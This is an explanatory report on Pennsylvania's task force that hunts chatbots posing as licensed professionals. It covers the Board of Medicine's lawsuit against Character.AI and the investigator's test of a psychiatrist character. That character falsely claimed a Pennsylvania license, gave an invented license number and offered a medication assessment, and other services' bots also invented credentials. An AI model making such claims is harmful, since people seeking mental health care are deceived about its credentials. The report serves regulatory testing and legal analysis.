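# Pennsylvania's Task Force on AI Chatbots That Pose as Licensed Professionals

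## What the task force is and why a licensing agency runs it

Pennsylvania's AI Task Force is a group of 12 Department of State employees who look for AI chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. It also appears in state documents as the AI Enforcement Task Force. Its job is to judge whether such chatbots are engaging in unlicensed practice under existing law, and what the department should do about those that are, according to the Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI* (February 2026). Unlicensed practice means doing the work of a licensed profession, or claiming the authority to do it, without a license.

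On May 1, 2026, the State Board of Medicine, which licenses medical doctors, filed the only publicly known lawsuit to come out of this work. It sued Character Technologies, the California company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist with a Pennsylvania license. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* called the suit the first enforcement action from the department's investigation. Officials indicated that more could follow.

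Pennsylvania's Department of State oversees elections together with the counties, registers businesses, regulates boxing and mixed martial arts, and licenses professions. Its head, Al Schmidt, described these duties to a state House committee in March (*Testimony of Secretary of the Commonwealth Al Schmidt*, 2026). The department doesn't supervise AI companies. It has authority over chatbots only because some of them claim to be members of professions it licenses.

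### How licensing works

A professional license is the state's permission to do work that is illegal without one. Applicants may have to meet minimum requirements for schooling, training or experience, pass exams and pay fees, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *A Comparison of State Occupational Licensure Requirements and Processes*. The work a license permits depends on the profession. Health professionals with the right credentials can, for example, diagnose patients, prescribe drugs or provide mental health care, according to *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*, the department's web page where the public can report a bot. The department also states there that no AI chatbot holds a license for any health care profession in Pennsylvania.

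A practice act is the statute that defines a profession and keeps outsiders from practicing it. For doctors, this is the Medical Practice Act. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the Character.AI case, quotes provisions of the act under which only a medical doctor may practice medicine and surgery or purport to practice it. No one else may use a title such as "physician" to suggest that they have the authority to practice, or "otherwise hold forth" as having it. This kind of claim is usually called holding out. Someone without a license who puts up a sign reading "physician" violates the act even before seeing a patient.

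The act also lets the board ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, without showing that anyone was injured. In a chatbot case, the state can therefore go to court with the record of a conversation rather than wait for a user to come to harm. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must forbid the conduct until the offender gets a license. The quoted provisions don't mention software, however, and the court in the Character.AI case has to decide whether a company practices medicine, or holds itself out as a doctor, when its program generates the words.

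Within the department, the Bureau of Professional and Occupational Affairs, which dates from 1963, provides staff and legal support to 29 licensing boards and commissions, each with its own statute. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2023) told a state Senate committee that they regulate more than a million people and businesses in nearly 130 occupations. Each board has seven to seventeen members, some from the profession and some from the general public, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *History of the Bureau*. The Governor appoints the members and the Senate confirms them. The members write the detailed rules for their profession. The Commissioner, who heads the bureau, issues the licenses and runs the boards' administration under the statute that FindLaw reproduces, and has a vote on all but two of the boards.

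Schmidt told the House committee that the Professional Compliance Office, part of the department's legal staff, reviews every complaint and can refer it to the Bureau of Enforcement and Investigation. The bureau has offices in Harrisburg, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Scranton, and its investigators closed 9,068 cases in 2025. They give their findings to the department's prosecuting attorneys, who decide whether to bring charges. If the case is against a licensed professional, a hearing examiner usually hears it and proposes a decision, and the board makes the final decision. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Process for Professional Licensing Complaints* lists penalties ranging from a warning letter to fines to loss of the license.

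The injunction matters so much here because a chatbot has no license to revoke. But investigators were pursuing people who had never held a license well before chatbots became a concern. The department's slides in the Pennsylvania House Professional Licensure Committee's *Informational Meeting Agenda* (2025), from ten months before the task force existed, list unlicensed practice among the things they investigate. The Character.AI case followed the same division of labor. An investigator from the enforcement bureau held the conversation with the chatbot, the department's chief counsel and two prosecuting attorneys signed the petition, and the Board of Medicine sued.

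The licensing agency is involved because the chatbots falsely claim to be licensed professionals, such as doctors or therapists. Without that claim, a complaint against a chatbot company would probably go to the Attorney General, who enforces the state's consumer protection law. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *File a Complaint Against a PA-Licensed Professional* directs complaints to the Attorney General when they concern businesses that none of the 29 boards license.

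### Companion chatbots and characters

The task force's main subject is the companion chatbot, an AI program built for ongoing personal or role-play conversation. State documents call it an "AI companion bot." It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The user talks to a character, a named personality with its own description and manner. Companies make some characters and users make others. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, White (2026) tested popular services for the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA. Some offered a ready-made character, while others needed a typed description to generate a doctor. According to the state's petition, Character.AI has more than twenty million monthly users, who have created over eighteen million characters.

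This design partly explains the false credentials. A model playing a doctor produces replies that a doctor might plausibly give, and the plausible reply to a question about a license is yes. The model can generate a license number in the same way. This can happen without anyone at the company writing the claim or knowing about it.

Pennsylvania's announcements refer to companion technologies, while its complaint page refers simply to chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people happen to use for company. The label should matter little under the law of unlicensed practice, because the Medical Practice Act applies to what someone does or claims and does not distinguish between kinds of product.

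### The budget address and the Carnegie announcement

Governor Josh Shapiro raised the matter in his annual budget address to the legislature. State Senator Hughes' *Budget Address*, a summary of the speech, dates it to February 3, 2026. Most of Shapiro's remarks on chatbots in *Governor Shapiro's 2026-27 Budget Address as Prepared for Delivery* concerned children. He worried that lonely teenagers were turning to these apps for advice instead of to a parent, friend or teacher. He then added that some bots claim to be real doctors, and that the state had already found bots claiming to be licensed to practice medicine in Pennsylvania. He did not name those bots or explain how the state had found them.

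Shapiro, a former attorney general of the state, called this dangerous and, "I would argue, illegal." A few sentences earlier he had described the field as "entirely unregulated." Both can be true because Pennsylvania had no law written to restrict companion chatbots, but its practice acts already forbade false claims to a license. Shapiro asked the legislature for four new rules on chatbots, but only the existing law was available immediately. He also directed the departments of State and Health, the State Police and his Office of General Counsel to explore every legal option against the apps' developers.

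The Department of State put up its complaint page in February, after the address, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State targets AI misinformation*. Shapiro announced the task force on Friday, February 27, 2026, according to *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI* (2026) from PAcast, the state's media service. He presented it together with the complaint process at a roundtable with students at a Boys & Girls Club in Carnegie, near Pittsburgh. He also said the administration would share information about complaints with Attorney General Dave Sunday and refer cases where necessary.

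The remaining item was an AI literacy toolkit, online guidance from six state departments for children, older people, people with intellectual disabilities, and people with mental health or substance use problems. It includes advice for parents on talking to children about companion chatbots, guidance for teachers, warnings about financial scams, and a link to the complaint form. By the time the state announced the Character.AI suit in May, people had opened the toolkit nearly 3,000 times, a small number for a state of about 13 million people.

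In Carnegie, the Governor said his administration had recently asked a chatbot whether it was a licensed mental health professional in Pennsylvania, and it answered yes, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Gov. Josh Shapiro announces safeguards for predatory AI practices*. Schmidt said at the same event that his department was involved because it houses the boards that license professionals, so officials can investigate whether a bot that poses as a doctor has broken the licensing rules.

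Schmidt was also more direct about the law than Shapiro had been. In the written announcement, he said a chatbot breaks the law if it poses as a licensed health professional and gives a Pennsylvanian physical or mental health care. The department had not yet tested that position in court. His wording is narrower than the Medical Practice Act in one respect, because under the act the false claim alone is illegal, even if the chatbot gives no care.

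### Who is on it and what created it

A department spokesperson confirmed to White that all twelve members are department employees (*A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*). The department did not answer Spotlight PA's questions about their names or how it had selected them, and it does not list them online. It promises on its complaint page that "trained experts" will review every complaint, but does not say what they are trained in. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the group includes a physician or a software engineer, or consists of the lawyers and investigators who would have received these cases anyway.

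The department also refused to identify the source of the complaint about Character.AI, which it called "confidential." It has a clear legal reason for this refusal. According to its 2025 slides for the House committee, complaints and investigations are confidential by law, and only the agency's final actions are public. As the slides describe it, that rule does not obviously cover the names of the employees who do the reviewing. Withholding those names contrasts oddly with the process for the licensing boards, whose members need Senate confirmation.

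There is no sign that an executive order, a statute or a budget line created the task force, and the Carnegie announcement cites none. Schmidt attributed the task force to "Governor Shapiro's direction," and Shapiro later told CNN, in remarks that White reports, that his administration had "challenged" the department to use the technology and see what risks it posed. *Shapiro Targets AI Bots in New Safety Push*, MyChesCo's local report on the Carnegie event, mentions only one executive order, from 2023, about the state government's own use of AI.

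Schmidt's budget testimony of March 5, 2026 supports the same conclusion. He told the House committee that the Governor had directed the department to use "existing statutory protections" against unlicensed practice by anyone, "human or algorithm." He mentioned no new statute or funding for this, although a budget hearing would have been the natural place to request money. The licensing bureau gets nothing from the state's general fund. License fees pay for its staff of more than 350, so if the twelve work there, fees from nurses, hairdressers and other licensees pay for their time.

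The task force appears to reorganize powers that the department already had. The petition against Character Technologies supports this reading because it rests entirely on the Board of Medicine's authority under the Medical Practice Act and does not mention the task force. The boards, investigators and prosecutors could have brought the same case in January 2026. The change in February was that the department assigned people to look for such cases and gave the public a place to report them. By March the task force had about ten cases under review, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *ICYMI*. By May its description also included licensed professionals who use companion chatbots inappropriately, a kind of misconduct that licensing agencies ordinarily handle.

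This task force is separate from the one on protecting children from AI that the state Senate voted for in June 2026. The Attorney General would lead that one, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Reacts to Pa. Senate, House Actions on Legislation*.

Relying on existing law let the administration act without waiting for the legislature, which had passed none of the Governor's four proposals by early May. It also limited the task force to violations of licensing law. Much of Shapiro's speech was about lonely children and chatbots that encourage self-harm. A companion chatbot can cause such harm while playing a friend or romantic partner, but the department has no case under the licensing laws unless the chatbot also does work that requires a professional license or claims the authority to do it.

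## How the task force finds and tests a chatbot

The department finds suspect chatbots through reports from the public and by having its own employees open accounts and try them. It has said little about how it handles these leads, but its complaint page, its procedure for ordinary licensing cases and the petition against Character Technologies show most of the steps from a tip to evidence in court.

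### The complaint channel

The Pennsylvania Department of State invites complaints on its page *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot* from anyone who has had a bad experience with a chatbot that provides unlicensed health care, or who suspects that someone else has. A parent can therefore report an app that only their child has used. The page has an online form, a telephone hotline and an email address. The department gives no advice there about what evidence to keep, such as screenshots, the date or the character's name. Some services have millions of characters, so an investigator who has only the company's name can't tell which one to open.

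The department warns about chatbots that share incorrect medical advice as well as chatbots that call themselves an "expert" in some way, and the Altoona Mirror described the complaint form as a place to report inappropriate medical guidance. Someone could therefore report bad advice from a chatbot that never claimed a license. That complaint would be harder to act on because the department would have to decide whether the advice amounted to practicing medicine, whereas it only has to check its own records to show that a license number is false.

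The complaint form seems to be new, but the telephone numbers and email address are the ones the Pennsylvania Department of State also gives for complaints about dentists, barbers and everyone else it licenses. The Shapiro Administration's summary of a roundtable with the Attorney General called the three a "dedicated form, hotline, and email address."

The department told White in early May 2026 that it had received 18 complaints since the launch in February. That is about six a month, compared with the thousands of ordinary complaints the department reviews each year. Several of the 18 may concern the same product, and some may describe nothing illegal. No later count appears to be public.

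The low number of complaints is weak evidence that the problem is rare. People who believe a chatbot is a real psychiatrist don't know there is anything to report, and those who treat the conversation as a game have no reason to complain. Complaints are more likely to come from worried relatives, or from people who read about the complaint page and then went looking for such chatbots. These complaints can help investigators find a product, but they can't be used to measure how many Pennsylvanians have talked to a chatbot posing as a doctor.

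### From complaint to investigation

The chatbot page includes a promise of expert review but no other details about what happens after someone submits the form. The department gives fuller instructions for complaints about people. Chatbot complaints probably follow the same process, although the department hasn't confirmed this.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State, ordinary complaints must be in writing but can be anonymous. Legal staff first check whether the conduct could violate a licensing law and whether one of the 29 boards has jurisdiction. They then decide what investigation is needed, if any. For a chatbot, jurisdiction presumably depends on the profession it claimed. The Board of Medicine would handle a character that plays a psychiatrist, and the Board of Psychology would handle one that plays a psychologist. The usual form also lets the sender look up the license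 of the person or business concerned. A chatbot has no license to look up, which may be one reason for the separate form.

It is unclear where the task force enters this process. In May the Pennsylvania Governor's Office described it as a group that reviews complaints about AI systems and unlicensed professional activity. Most likely, its members do the first screening or advise on it, and the department's regular investigators and prosecutors then take over. The Character.AI case is consistent with this, since an investigator from the enforcement bureau ran the test, but nobody has said whether he is one of the task force's twelve members.

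Investigators ordinarily interview witnesses and collect documents. In a chatbot case, the user is the closest equivalent to a witness, and the best document is the saved conversation. The company may also have a copy, but the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition cites no internal company records. The department took its figure for Character.AI's monthly users from a company blog post and its count of characters from a statistics website. The rest of its evidence about the chatbot comes from what an investigator could see as a user.

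The department also didn't use an outside expert, as far as the petition shows. In a case that the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2019) reviewed, a state investigator wrote a report on a complaint of unprofessional conduct, and the bureau then had a psychologist examine the findings and write a second report. That kind of case depends on whether a professional met the standards of the field, which isn't at issue when a chatbot gives a false license number. But the department would probably want an expert if it tried to prove that a chatbot's advice was dangerous.

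Ordinary cases of unlicensed practice often end with an order from a licensing board. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Disciplinary Actions January 2026* (2026) includes a man who kept practicing as a chiropractor after the board revoked his license. The board ordered him to stop and to pay a $10,000 penalty, plus $4,735.20 for the investigation. Boards can handle false claims to a title the same way. An opinion by Judge McGinley (2014) concerns a man who had never held a psychology license. The department charged him in November 2011, and the Board of Psychology fined him and ordered him to stop holding himself out as a psychologist. The case reached Commonwealth Court only because he challenged the order, and the court issued its opinion in August 2014. The Board of Medicine instead started its case against Character Technologies in Commonwealth Court, where it asked for an injunction.

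### Why the department looked at Character.AI

Shapiro and his Department of State have explained the choice of company differently. In the CNN interview that the Governor's Office transcribed, Shapiro said his administration had ordered a search. The department refused to tell White who had complained, which implies that somebody had. The petition mentions neither a complaint nor an order from the Governor.

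Both accounts can be true. An outsider may have named Character.AI in a tip after the Governor ordered the search. The department also accepts complaints from all sources, so an employee who came across the character might have filed one.

The timing gives Shapiro's version some support. When he publicized the complaint portal in Carnegie, the department was already investigating chatbots that claimed to be licensed mental health professionals, according to WESA's *Gov. Shapiro urges Pennsylvanians to report AI chatbots*. More than three weeks earlier, he had told the legislature that the state had found bots with false medical licenses. So some kind of testing began before most Pennsylvanians could have known where to complain. The timing doesn't explain how the department arrived at this company.

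If one of the 18 complaints led to the suit against Character.AI, the complaint channel has already produced a serious case from very few tips. If employees chose Character.AI themselves, perhaps because it is large and well known, the suit is no evidence that public tips lead to cases. Smaller services would then be tested only if a state employee thought to try them.

### The conversation with "Emilie"

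The Pennsylvania Department of State describes the test in fourteen paragraphs of its petition. William C. King, a professional conduct investigator, verified the facts under legal penalty for false statements. He probably also held the conversation with the chatbot, though the petition gives only the job title of the investigator who did.

The investigator was in Harrisburg when he opened an account on Character.AI's website, which ties the conversation to Pennsylvania, as a case under the state's licensing law requires. The account was free, so any resident with internet access could have opened one. Shapiro said on CNN that the investigators had not masked who they were. That is true of the registration, because the investigator used his Commonwealth email address and the company could in principle have seen that a state employee had signed up. In the conversation, though, he played a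 patient, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, and nothing in the petition suggests that the address affected the character's replies.

Before approaching any doctor character, the investigator used the site's prompts to create his own character, through which he talked to the others. The petition doesn't describe this character. This omission matters because the text the model replied to may have included the investigator's profile. If the profile mentioned Pennsylvania or an illness, it could have made some of the later answers more likely.

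He then searched for "psychiatry" and got a large number of characters, so a user who wants psychiatric help on the service can find something that looks like it within seconds. The department doesn't say how many characters came up or how many he tried, which means nobody can tell whether Emilie was typical. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office wrote that characters on the service had claimed to be licensed medical professionals, and that "in one instance" a chatbot falsely claimed a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid number. Investigators may therefore have talked to several characters and heard the Pennsylvania claim from only one.

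The character he chose, Emilie, had the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." In one respect this is the firmest evidence in the petition, because the text was there before he typed anything and didn't depend on what the model generated that day. But "You are her patient" also reads like the premise of a story, and Character Technologies says its characters are fiction. The petition doesn't identify who wrote the description or created Emilie.

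As of April 17, 2026, the service showed about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie, so the character was open to the public and in regular use. The figure doesn't show how many people used the character, because the petition doesn't define an interaction and one user can account for many. It also doesn't show how many users were in Pennsylvania, how many asked about a license, or how many took the character for a real doctor.

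The investigator told the character that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. By the department's account, he had reported only symptoms until then, which is the best evidence that the character acted like a doctor with little prompting.

He next asked whether it could do the assessment to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." The question was useful because a counselor may also offer an assessment, but deciding whether a patient needs medication is closer to a physician's work. Shapiro said on CNN that the chatbot was giving medical advice within minutes and that the information was "really dangerous." The petition quotes no recommendation of a drug or any other treatment, so the published evidence that the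 chatbot claimed a doctor's authority is stronger than the evidence that it gave dangerous advice.

The character also said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years and was fully registered as a psychiatrist with the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in Britain. These claims support the charge that it posed as a doctor, but they aren't claims to a Pennsylvania license, and British registration wouldn't allow anyone to practice in the state.

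So the investigator asked Emilie whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, his home state. The chatbot replied, "I actually am licensed in PA," and added that it had once spent some time working in Philadelphia. By the department's own account, the investigator named Pennsylvania first. His question was leading, and yes was the answer that fit the role, so the exchange can't show that Emilie would have brought up a Pennsylvania license without prompting. But it does show that a patient who sensibly asked about the doctor's credentials would have been falsely reassured, and that the invented detail about Philadelphia would have made the claim more convincing.

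Finally, the character gave a license number, PS306189. The petition doesn't record whether the investigator asked for it. This was the easiest of the character's statements to disprove. The department reported that the number is not a valid license number for practicing medicine and surgery in Pennsylvania.

Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist but gave a number in the format of a psychologist's license. Psychiatrists, unlike psychologists, are medical doctors, and the licenses of medical doctors in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Disciplinary Actions August 2025* (2025) begin with MD. The one psychologist on that list has a license that begins with PS, and so does a psychologist whom the Pennsylvania Department of State (2025) disciplined that June.

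This makes the petition's wording narrower than it first appears. No psychologist's license number is valid for practicing medicine, so the statement would be true even if PS306189 belonged to someone. The number probably doesn't belong to anyone. Both of the psychologists' numbers on the lists start with a zero after the letters, far below 306189, a mismatch one would expect from an invented number, although two examples can't settle the matter. Kindroid, the maker of another companion chatbot, confirmed that its own model invents license numbers and can't consult the state's registry, according to White (2026), *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as*.

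The petition includes only short quotations from the conversation, and the department published it without a transcript. It omits the date of the conversation, the version of the model and any mention of the warnings about fiction that Character.AI displays. It also doesn't record whether the investigator asked Emilie if it was a real person. The department would have much better evidence of deception if Emilie had insisted that it was human, whereas the license claim would look more like part of a game if it had admitted to being an AI program. The Medical Practice Act may not require proof that anyone was deceived, but a judge or a member of the public would need the whole conversation to know how misleading Emilie was.

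### What this kind of test catches and misses

The method works best on explicit false credentials, where a mistaken accusation is unlikely. Shapiro said the investigators needed only a few minutes after opening an account to get a false license number, whereas investigating the chiropractor cost thousands of dollars. Twelve employees could check many characters at that rate.

Investigators first have to find the chatbots. A search for "psychiatry" finds characters whose public listings match the word. It may miss a character described as a kind listener that claims a license only when a user asks for help, and it won't find characters that only their creators can see. Replika and Nomi have no ready-made characters to search because they require users to create their own, as White reported. An investigator can create a doctor on these services and question it, but has then helped create the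 role being tested. White's Replika character at first said it couldn't give medical advice, and produced a false license number only after he told it that it was a doctor. That result shows that the product permits the claim, but not whether an ordinary user would come across it.

The task force could partly address this problem by varying its questions. An investigator could describe symptoms and wait to see whether the character mentions a license, then ask where it is allowed to practice, and name Pennsylvania only at the end. The Emilie conversation may have gone roughly this way, since the British license came up before the Pennsylvania one, but the petition doesn't include enough of it to tell. The investigator could also ask the same character about other states. If it claimed a license in every state named, the question would have prompted the Pennsylvania claim.

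Testing is also difficult because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers in different conversations. The license number in the petition apparently did not belong to an actual doctor, but after the suit became public, the television station WNEP reported in a headline that the bot had given it one that did.

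Suppose, for illustration, that a character falsely claims a license in one of every ten conversations in which someone asks. A single test would miss the problem nine times out of ten. Ten tests would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, chance of catching it at least once, and 22 tests would have a 90 percent chance. One false claim is enough to show that a character can make them, and the Board of Medicine built its case on one conversation. But a single conversation without a false claim is very weak evidence that a character is safe, so it would be a mistake for the task force to close a complaint because one attempt to reproduce it had failed.

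A company can also replace the model, add a filter or delete a character overnight, so an investigator who returns a month later may be testing something different. Replika told White that it had taken measures to address valid concerns raised in Pennsylvania's suit, but didn't elaborate. Because the task force can't count on being able to repeat a test for a judge, it has to save the full conversation when it happens, with the date and the character's description. Members of the public can't count on repeating their conversations either, so the lack of advice about screenshots on the complaint page is a weakness.

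These limits would matter most if the state won an injunction and had to check whether the company was obeying it. Thirty conversations without a false claim would be good evidence that a character no longer makes one in every ten conversations. But if the character made one in every hundred, investigators would still see none in thirty conversations about three times out of four. At that rate, a popular character could still claim false credentials to many people. To detect such a low rate reliably, investigators would have to run hundreds of tests on each character or obtain the company's records of what its characters tell users.

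## The lawsuit against Character.AI and the arguments against it

The board's suit is case 220 MD 2026 in Commonwealth Court, a statewide court that hears cases by and against the state government. The board sued only Character Technologies, a Delaware corporation with its main office in Redwood City, California, and not the company's executives or whoever created Emilie. The Pennsylvania Department of State's petition has one count, violation of the Medical Practice Act, and no consumer protection claim.

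### The order the state wants

The board wants the court to order the company to stop the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery. It asks for no fine or damages, so losing would cost the company little directly. Obeying the order could cost more, because the board doesn't specify what would have to change. The company might delete every character that plays a doctor, or keep them and block any mention of a license. If a judge granted the request as worded, the two sides would probably argue about which of these was enough.

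The Pennsylvania Governor's Office announced that the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop the conduct while the court decides the case. The petition doesn't request one, and no separate application appears to be public. Without a temporary order, the suit doesn't require the company to change anything until the case ends. To get one, the state would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that a later order couldn't repair. Harm would be easier to show because Pennsylvania courts generally treat the violation of a statute as irreparable harm in itself.

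The suit is based on section 422.38 of the act, which lets the board seek an injunction. The section forbids any person to practice medicine, or to "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a valid license. An injunction would last until the offender got a license. Since a corporation can't get a medical license, an injunction against Character Technologies would in effect be permanent. The section also doesn't rule out other civil or criminal penalties, which the state could pursue later.

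### Four kinds of forbidden conduct

Under a different section, 422.10, people who aren't medical doctors may not practice medicine and surgery, purport to practice it, hold forth as authorized to practice it by using a title, or "otherwise hold forth" as authorized. The Emilie conversation fits some of these prohibitions better than others.

The charge of actually practicing medicine has the weakest support. According to Cooley, a law firm that wrote about the case for technology companies, the act's definition of medicine and surgery covers the art and science of curing disease and preserving health, with or without drugs. Read literally, that would include a running coach, so a court would have to narrow it. Emilie responded to a list of symptoms by mentioning depression and offering to book an assessment. A first visit to a psychiatrist might begin the same way, but the board doesn't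 allege that the assessment took place or that Emilie recommended a treatment. The ban on attempting to offer to practice fits these facts better, because Emilie made the offer whether or not the investigator accepted it.

Purporting to practice medicine is easier to show. Emilie claimed seven years of practice and told the investigator that judging whether medication might help was part of a doctor's work. A person who said this to a stranger with symptoms of depression would appear to be practicing medicine, even if no treatment followed.

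The act lists several titles, including "physician" and "doctor of medicine," and makes clear that the list is incomplete. The board argues that Emilie used the title "Psychiatrist." Emilie never uses that word in the lines the board quotes, but the character's public description was "Doctor of psychiatry," which means the same thing to most people.

The board's best evidence is the character's claim to a Pennsylvania license and the false license number it gave. Both fall under the last heading, and a judge can weigh them without deciding what counts as medicine. The number had a psychologist's prefix, but that is a poor defense because the character had just called itself a doctor. Cooley's lawyers think the bar for proving a violation appears low.

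The board's treatment of false claims of authority as the practice of medicine is less secure than its facts. Section 422.38 authorizes injunctions against the unlawful *practice* of medicine. Section 422.10 forbids false claims of authority as well as unlawful practice, but making such claims isn't described as practice in the quoted text. The board introduces that section's list as the act's definition of unauthorized practice, and asserts that giving a false license number "constitutes" such practice.

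A judge may well agree, because it would be odd for the legislature to forbid false claims and leave the board no way to stop them. But if the judge read section 422.38 narrowly, the board would have to prove practice or an offer to practice, so the offer of an assessment would matter more than the license number.

### Fiction and disclaimers

Character Technologies declined to comment on the suit but pointed to its service's disclaimers that characters aren't real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction," and that users shouldn't rely on them for professional advice, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. A spokesperson also described the characters as "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying," in a statement quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

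The serious argument behind these statements is that to hold forth as a doctor means making a claim the audience is supposed to believe, and a company that labels every conversation as fiction hasn't done that. Similarly, nobody thinks an actor who plays a surgeon on television breaks a licensing law by saying "I'm a doctor." Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that Character.AI might face different ethical questions from ChatGPT or Claude because it openly markets itself as a place for role-play.

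But a television surgeon doesn't ask a viewer about his mood and offer him an appointment. Emilie was replying to symptoms that the investigator presented as his own, and when he asked about credentials, the answer contradicted the disclaimers. The provisions the board quotes also have no exception for people who add a warning. Someone who saw patients in an office marked "Doctor" could hardly escape the act by posting a notice that everything said there was fiction.

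Several outside lawyers doubt that the disclaimers will be enough. Alston & Bird's lawyers think the defense may struggle because Emilie's claims about its credentials were so specific. In TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, Jordan Cohen, a health care lawyer at Akerman, advised developers not to treat disclaimers as a safe harbor, though he considers it an open question whether they will protect Character.AI. The law firm McDermott is firmer, telling clients in *Character flaw* (2026) that they can't rely solely on disclaimers if their product claims professional credentials. Cooley's lawyers warn that a disclaimer can even hurt a company, because it may show that the company knew the law.

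These predictions come from firms that advise companies on how to avoid lawsuits, so the firms have reason to be cautious. The one court decision that Cooley cites about disclaimers concerns surgical gloves and federal rules on medical devices. Knowledge of the law may matter less here than in other cases, because the quoted parts of the Medical Practice Act don't require the state to prove intent. The board hasn't offered evidence on whether users pay attention to the warnings, which is a separate, factual question.

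### Who is doing the practicing

A user seems to have created Emilie. Dechert's summary of the case and Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* both call the character user-created, although the petition doesn't state this. Character.AI could therefore argue that if anyone held Emilie out as a doctor, it was that user. Alston & Bird's lawyers consider a platform's responsibility for user-created characters a significant unsettled question.

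In its petition, the board offers two theories of how the company practiced medicine. In one paragraph, it accuses the company of doing so "by allowing" a character to pose as a doctor. In another, it accuses the company of doing so through its own AI system. The first theory is weaker because a landlord who rents an office to a fake doctor may be in legal trouble, but few people would say that the landlord is practicing medicine.

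The second theory fits the license claim well. The creator supplied a name and a premise, but the company's model generated the sentence in which Emilie claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania. McDermott's lawyers similarly say that the company may not have written the false claims directly but may have enabled them through its platform's design.

This answer could be weaker if Emilie's creator had typed a Pennsylvania license and a number into the character's instructions, because the model would then only have been repeating them. Character.AI lets creators write longer instructions for a character, which other users may not be able to see. In its petition, the department doesn't report having seen any such instructions, and only the company or the creator could easily produce them.

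The company might also argue that it isn't a "person" covered by the act's ban on unlicensed practice. The Governor's Office describes the law as covering "any individual or entity," but the text the board quotes uses "any person." Pennsylvania's general rules for reading statutes define a person to include a corporation unless the context clearly indicates otherwise. The company could argue that the context does so here, since the act directs the court to enjoin "him" until "he" has a license, and only a human being can earn one. The likely reply is that this reading would let a company hire unlicensed people to see patients and then claim that the law didn't apply to it. A legislature that wanted to keep unlicensed people out of medicine is unlikely to have exempted companies, which can never qualify for a license.

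Leben thinks the case raises a newer question of whether a chatbot can practice medicine. The Associated Press report contrasts practicing medicine with merely repeating material from the internet. The board can avoid part of the problem because it accuses the company of practicing through Emilie, much as a company might act through any other tool, and doesn't ask the court to treat Emilie as a person or a doctor. The board still has to show that the chatbot's words count as the company's conduct.

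The company could also argue that Delaware's recent law on health care titles would be unnecessary if older laws already covered chatbots. Cooley's lawyers note that the Delaware law bars any "nonhuman entity," including an AI agent, from using those titles. The argument isn't very persuasive, because legislatures often pass laws to remove doubt, and a Delaware statute from 2026 is weak evidence of what Pennsylvania's legislature meant when it passed the Medical Practice Act in 1985.

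### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection extends to many claims under state law. If a user posts a defamatory review, for example, the injured business can generally sue the user but not the website.

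Character Technologies hasn't publicly raised Section 230 against Pennsylvania, but Jordan Cohen predicts that it will. He also thinks courts may hesitate to give chatbots broad protection, because developers fine-tune their models and write system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's replies. In his view, this makes developers more involved than a company that stores someone's article on a server.

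The outcome probably depends on which of Emilie's words are at issue. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for information it helped create. A user apparently wrote the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient," so the company has a good argument that it only hosted those words. If a court agreed, the board would lose its only evidence from before the investigator began typing.

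The license claim is different because the company's model produced it. The company could reply that the model only elaborates on what people give it, since the creator made the character a doctor and the investigator brought up Pennsylvania. But nobody is known to have supplied the license number PS306189, and if no user did, the company seems to be the only plausible source.

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an attachment to one of its characters. The company's motion to dismiss didn't explicitly cite Section 230, according to Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide*. Its lawyers may have thought the argument weak or been saving it for later.

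### The First Amendment

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company relied instead on the First Amendment. It argued in its motion to dismiss that Garcia's suit would "impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users to take part in and receive protected speech, according to ClickOrlando's *Artificial intelligence company seeks dismissal of lawsuit over 14-year-old's suicide* (2025). Tech Edition reports that the motion was based on the users' rights rather than the company's own. The company hasn't publicly made this argument in the Pennsylvania case.

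On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss Garcia's claims on this ground, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of a large language model is speech. The decision came at an early stage of the case, and she did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech.

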